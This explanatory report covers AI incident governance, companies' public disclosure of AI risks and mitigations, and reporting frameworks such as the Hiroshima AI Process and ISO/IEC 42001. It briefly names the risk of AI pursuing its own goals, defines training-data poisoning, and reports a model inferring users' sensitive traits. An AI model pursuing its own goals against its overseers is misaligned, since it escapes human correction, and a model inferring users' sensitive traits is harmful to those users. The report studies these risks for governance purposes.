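MITRE has since turned LILAC into a software toolkit that detects risky output while a chatbot is running. It includes 23 measures of problematic content, each of which uses a language model to judge the chatbot's text. A developer could use these to compare how often a problem occurs with and without a particular strategy. That comparison would be a much better basis for linking the strategy to the problem than a plausible explanation.

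### Linking responses to the way harm happens

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, groups incidents by how the harm came about. She derived six mechanisms from a close study of more than 200 incidents and then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which results from using a system in a particular setting even if it works as intended.

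The mechanism affects which mitigation could help. Security measures can reduce misuse and attacks but do nothing about integration harm. Performance tests can reduce AI failures, but they do not make a human overseer more attentive. For systems designed to harm, Hoffmann suggests banning unacceptable uses and applying clear rules and independent oversight to uses that society accepts, such as some military ones. These links are Hoffmann's recommendations and do not record what anyone did after the incidents.

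### Whether the response worked

News articles usually appear soon after an incident, before anyone can know whether the response will prevent another. The headline of the YouTube Kids article, which says the app "is STILL showing disturbing videos", suggests that earlier efforts had failed. An apology, a removed channel and a new detection system count equally in the labels, regardless of what happened afterwards.

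To find out whether a response worked, researchers need to know what caused the incident and whether similar incidents later became rarer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes both kinds of analysis as being at an early stage. Comparing many incidents also requires a common taxonomy and reporting system. Even then, a drop in reports might only mean that journalists had lost interest or that fewer people were using the system.

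Measuring the fault itself can provide better evidence. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a case in which independent auditors published the differences in several AI systems' error rates, and the providers then narrowed those differences. The evidence of improvement was a measured change in the systems, so it did not depend on company promises or on what newspapers chose to report.

Companies seldom leave a public record of learning from a particular incident. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risk statements that the companies involved filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before and after each one. The company revised its description of the risk to refer to the incident in only 1% of cases.

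## What large companies report about risks and mitigations

Besides securities filings, many companies publish sustainability reports, codes of ethics and AI policies, which can also describe AI risks and the company's response to them. Saeri and colleagues searched such documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of the 24 risk subdomains each company acknowledged. They also planned to record which mitigations the companies reported for each risk, but dropped this because companies rarely gave enough detail to link mitigations to risks.

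### How the study worked

The sample contains the 100 companies with the highest market value on 15 December 2025, plus 100 picked at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. In early 2026 the researchers searched company websites, collected every company's latest annual report, and used AI agents to look for documents they had missed. This gave them 539 documents, about two fifths of them annual reports. In June they emailed the companies to ask for corrections. The email reached 173 of them, and 16 replied.

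OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled the passages that mentioned AI, and a human reviewer then decided whether each company acknowledged each risk. An acknowledgement is any public statement by the company that a risk exists or is relevant, even if it describes no response. A single sentence about deepfake fraud in a long annual report would be enough. Because this standard is so easy to meet, a missing acknowledgement is more informative than a recorded one.

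For estimates about the 1,000 largest companies, each company in the top 100 counts once and each randomly chosen company counts nine times, since 100 of them represent 900. For example, 68 of the top 100 acknowledged at least one risk, and the published estimate implies that 35 of the other 100 did:

(68 × 1 + 35 × 9) ÷ 1,000 = 38%

### Which risks companies acknowledge

The other 32 companies in the top 100 acknowledged no AI risk. Among the top 1,000, Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. The average was 2.9 risks per company in the top 100 and 1.1 in the top 1,000.

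The table compares some of the results with the Delphi study's estimates of the chance that each risk causes severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments add no further mitigations.

| Risk | Top 100 acknowledging it | Top 1,000 (estimate) | Experts' chance of severe or catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | 50% |
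| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% | 44% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 25% | 10.6% | 37% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | 52% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | 54% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 2% | 0.2% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% | 53% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0.0% | 50% |

The first five risks account for more than half of all acknowledgements. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and power centralisation are among the five risks that experts rated most severe, yet companies almost never mention them. The 0.9% for competitive dynamics comes entirely from Wolters Kluwer, an information services firm, which warned that some vendors might cut corners to stay competitive.

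Across all 23 risks, the rank correlation between severity and acknowledgement is −0.16 (confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). With so few risks, a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. The near-absence of those three severe risks is a firmer result.

Companies in sectors that experts consider more vulnerable to a risk are more likely to mention it. But companies in "extremely vulnerable" sectors did not mention the risk 77% of the time. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination, while only Google and IBM acknowledged that a system might pursue its own goals.

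The excerpts that Saeri and colleagues publish show that the labels can be misleading. PepsiCo and T-Mobile are counted under weapons and cyberattacks because they warn that hackers will use AI against them. Disney, Apple and L'Oréal are counted under devaluation of human effort because they discuss uncertain copyright, including who owns AI-made content. These are mostly dangers to the companies themselves. The researchers note that when companies can choose which risks to report, they tend to favour those that affect their own finances, which would also explain why no company mentions power centralisation. The 25% figure for devaluation of human effort is therefore weak evidence that companies are worried about artists' livelihoods.

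*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) reports that the share of US companies mentioning AI risk in their annual filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many companies gave few details of their mitigations.

### Mitigations without a stated risk

Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the top 100 companies, and an estimated 38.6% of the top 1,000, reported at least one mitigation. Only 68 of the top 100 acknowledged any risk, so at least three reported a mitigation without acknowledging a risk. Nearly all the reported mitigations lacked the detail needed to tell which risk they addressed.

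The researchers did not publish which types of mitigation companies reported. They had sorted the mitigations using an unreleased draft taxonomy, which they later revised heavily. Human reviewers agreed reasonably well on whether a passage reported a mitigation, but poorly on which type it was (0.24 to 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers attribute the poor agreement to the draft's indistinct categories and the companies' vague descriptions. The study therefore cannot show whether large companies rely more on testing, committees or filters.

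The vagueness also weakens the figure of 71, because it is hard to be confident that an action reduces a risk when a reviewer cannot tell which risk it addresses. The figure is best read as the number of companies that claim to be doing something about AI risk.

The study examined how companies manage AI as a whole, so it excluded model cards and similar documents about individual systems. This may have made companies look vaguer than they are. Developers often use such documents to describe tests and safeguards for particular risks, so links between risks and mitigations may be more common there. The exclusion matters much less for an insurer or a food manufacturer that publishes no model cards.

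British evidence also suggests that detail is scarce. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which used language models to study annual reports, found that 41.2% of reports in 2025 mentioned AI as a risk. Only 4.3% described a specific mechanism and supported it with details such as a control in use, a named system or a measurable target. Most of the others were moderately informative rather than boilerplate, but they lacked this detail.

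### What an outsider can judge

L'Oréal's code of ethics, one of the documents in the company study, shows why mitigations should be linked to specific risks. The company promises not to over-rely on algorithmic decisions without "safeguards and human oversight", but the passage names only the general risk of over-reliance, not the harm that the human should look for. Someone overseeing software that screens job applicants should look for qualified people whom it rejected unfairly, while someone overseeing software that writes advertisements should check for false claims and copied images. These tasks need different skills, so an outsider who does not know which one the company means cannot tell whether the overseer is qualified or sees the right cases.

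Elsewhere in the same code, L'Oréal discusses a tool that identifies skin problems but works less well on some skin tones. The company tells staff not to put a tool on the market unless it serves all consumers. This links a risk, unequal performance, to a mitigation, withholding the product. A journalist or regulator could check whether the company follows this rule by testing its apps on a range of skin tones.

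A company can also name a risk but describe its mitigation vaguely. Baidu reports "targeted content governance measures" against harmful AI-generated content, which could mean filters, human moderators or a written policy. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, is more specific about how it protects against data poisoning, in which attackers plant misleading examples in a model's training data. It requires suppliers to keep a catalogue of trusted data sources, which a customer could ask to see.

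Microsoft provides the most useful example because it also reports a result. Its testers checked whether a model would infer sensitive characteristics, such as personality or country of origin, from a user's voice. The model did so in 27% of test prompts, and the rate fell to 0.4% after Microsoft added an instruction not to. This gives outsiders enough detail to question the risk, the measure and the size of the effect. For instance, the test prompts may not resemble what real users say, and a determined user might get around the instruction.

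### The Hiroshima AI Process

Companies could report more of this information if a reporting framework included questions about it. The most prominent international framework comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large economies launched in 2023. The G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a framework through which organisations publish reports on how they follow the code.

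The original questionnaire, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 mostly open questions in seven sections. One asks what steps an organisation takes to address risks and vulnerabilities throughout an AI system's life, which a company could answer by listing measures without naming any risks. Other questions name harmful bias, privacy or copyright, so the answers are linked to a risk. No question names weapons, fraud or loss of control over a system. According to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questions follow the code's 11 actions, which probably explains why the framework is organised by what companies do rather than by what could go wrong.

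*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one focused on its models. The reviewers concluded that this freedom over length and scope helped very different organisations take part but made their answers hard to compare.

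The OECD launched version 2.0 of its form on 28 May 2026. OECD (2026) describes it as simpler, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and new coverage of AI agents. More than 50 organisations had already pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Saeri and colleagues consider it an improvement. Some answer options refer to specific risk areas, and one question invites organisations to describe situations in which their systems could pose intolerable risk. But the OECD still does not ask which AI risks an organisation faces or which mitigation addresses which risk, so a company could complete the form without naming any of its own risks.

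OECD (2026) said in announcing the new version that participants provide "comparable information on their AI practices". Readers can now more easily count together two companies that select the same answer on red teaming, even if the companies tested for different risks. Adding a field for the risk each practice is meant to reduce would show the difference.

In its terms, the OECD makes organisations solely responsible for the accuracy of their reports and warns that recognition under the scheme does not certify compliance with the code. Requiring organisations to link risks to mitigations would make their claims clearer, but someone other than the OECD would still have to check them.

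### The statement of controls in ISO/IEC 42001

According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires organisations that follow it to produce a statement that lists every control and justifies including or excluding each one. This helps with blank cells in a table linking risks to mitigations, because a reader can see whether the organisation considered a control and, if it left the control out, why.

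However, the organisation has to justify each control but doesn't have to link it to a risk. For example, it could include human oversight because a law or an important customer demands it, without naming the harm that the oversight should prevent. The statement is also mainly for the organisation and its auditors, so outsiders may never see it. The researchers suggest that companies report publicly against a fixed list of controls, such as those in the standard or the 72 subcategories of NIST's general framework, and name the risks that each control addresses.

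### A three-tier proposal

A company that had to report on all 24 risks would probably write a great deal of filler. Saeri and colleagues propose three tiers instead:

- Every large company would report on a few widely shared risks, such as cyberattacks that use AI.
- Companies would add the risks to which their sector is especially vulnerable, such as fraud in finance.
- Companies would add the risks for which their role makes them responsible, such as multi-agent risks for those that deploy AI.

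A bank that uses AI would therefore report on all three examples. The tiers determine which risks a company must discuss, and the researchers separately recommend that the company state which mitigations address those risks.

How much this narrows the list depends on where regulators set the thresholds. The Delphi experts judged companies in the top 100 "extremely vulnerable" to an average of about eight risks each, nearly three times as many as the companies acknowledged. The threshold for roles matters even more. Experts gave deployers "primary" responsibility for only two risks, environmental harm and multi-agent risks, but "high" responsibility for all the others they rated, so lowering the threshold from "primary" to "high" would add nearly every risk to a deployer's list.

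The researchers use climate reporting as a precedent. Companies first disclosed emissions inconsistently, then a common framework appeared, and some governments made reporting compulsory. After Britain required listed companies to report emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European competitors. The comparison supports compulsory reporting in general, but emissions have a common unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide, and AI risks do not. Two companies' measures against discrimination would be much harder to compare than their emissions, even if both named the risk.

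### Limits and objections

A company may manage a risk well without saying so publicly, perhaps to protect a competitive advantage, or it may publish an impressive policy that its staff ignore. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish these cases, and they expect it underestimates what companies do. *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a May 2026 presentation by study co-author Thompson, lists as open questions what organisations do privately and which mitigations best fit which risks. The team hopes to survey companies about their internal practices.

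The sample also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, because none was publicly listed. This probably lowers the figure for dangerous capabilities, which are the main subject of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI and Anthropic do report through the Hiroshima scheme. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for organisations joining the scheme from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists both among the 25 participants in its first version.

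Publishing more does not guarantee better practice. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's latest comparison of AI companies was a C+, which went to Anthropic. OpenAI received a C and DeepSeek failed.

Publishing some details would also help attackers. A company can safely say that it worries about theft of its models, but it would be unwise to describe exactly how it guards them. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies give sensitive details to regulators in confidence, as well as reporting publicly. Few such channels exist for AI, and most of those cover incidents or the developers of the most advanced models.

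Box-ticking is harder to avoid. Research on environmental reporting finds that companies sometimes disclose information instead of changing what they do. If regulators required a link for every mitigation, a company could comply by linking "human oversight" to all 24 risks. Regulators could discourage this by asking for fewer links and more evidence. For example, they could ask each company for its main measure against each of its three most serious risks, with a test result like Microsoft's where one exists.

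Bogen and colleagues doubt that public reporting alone can assure good risk management, but they found that preparing a Hiroshima report had internal benefits. Less experienced organisations may use it to improve their processes, and more experienced ones to coordinate between departments. If staff had to write down the risk that each measure addresses, they might discover that three teams are working on fraud and nobody is checking the recruitment software for bias.
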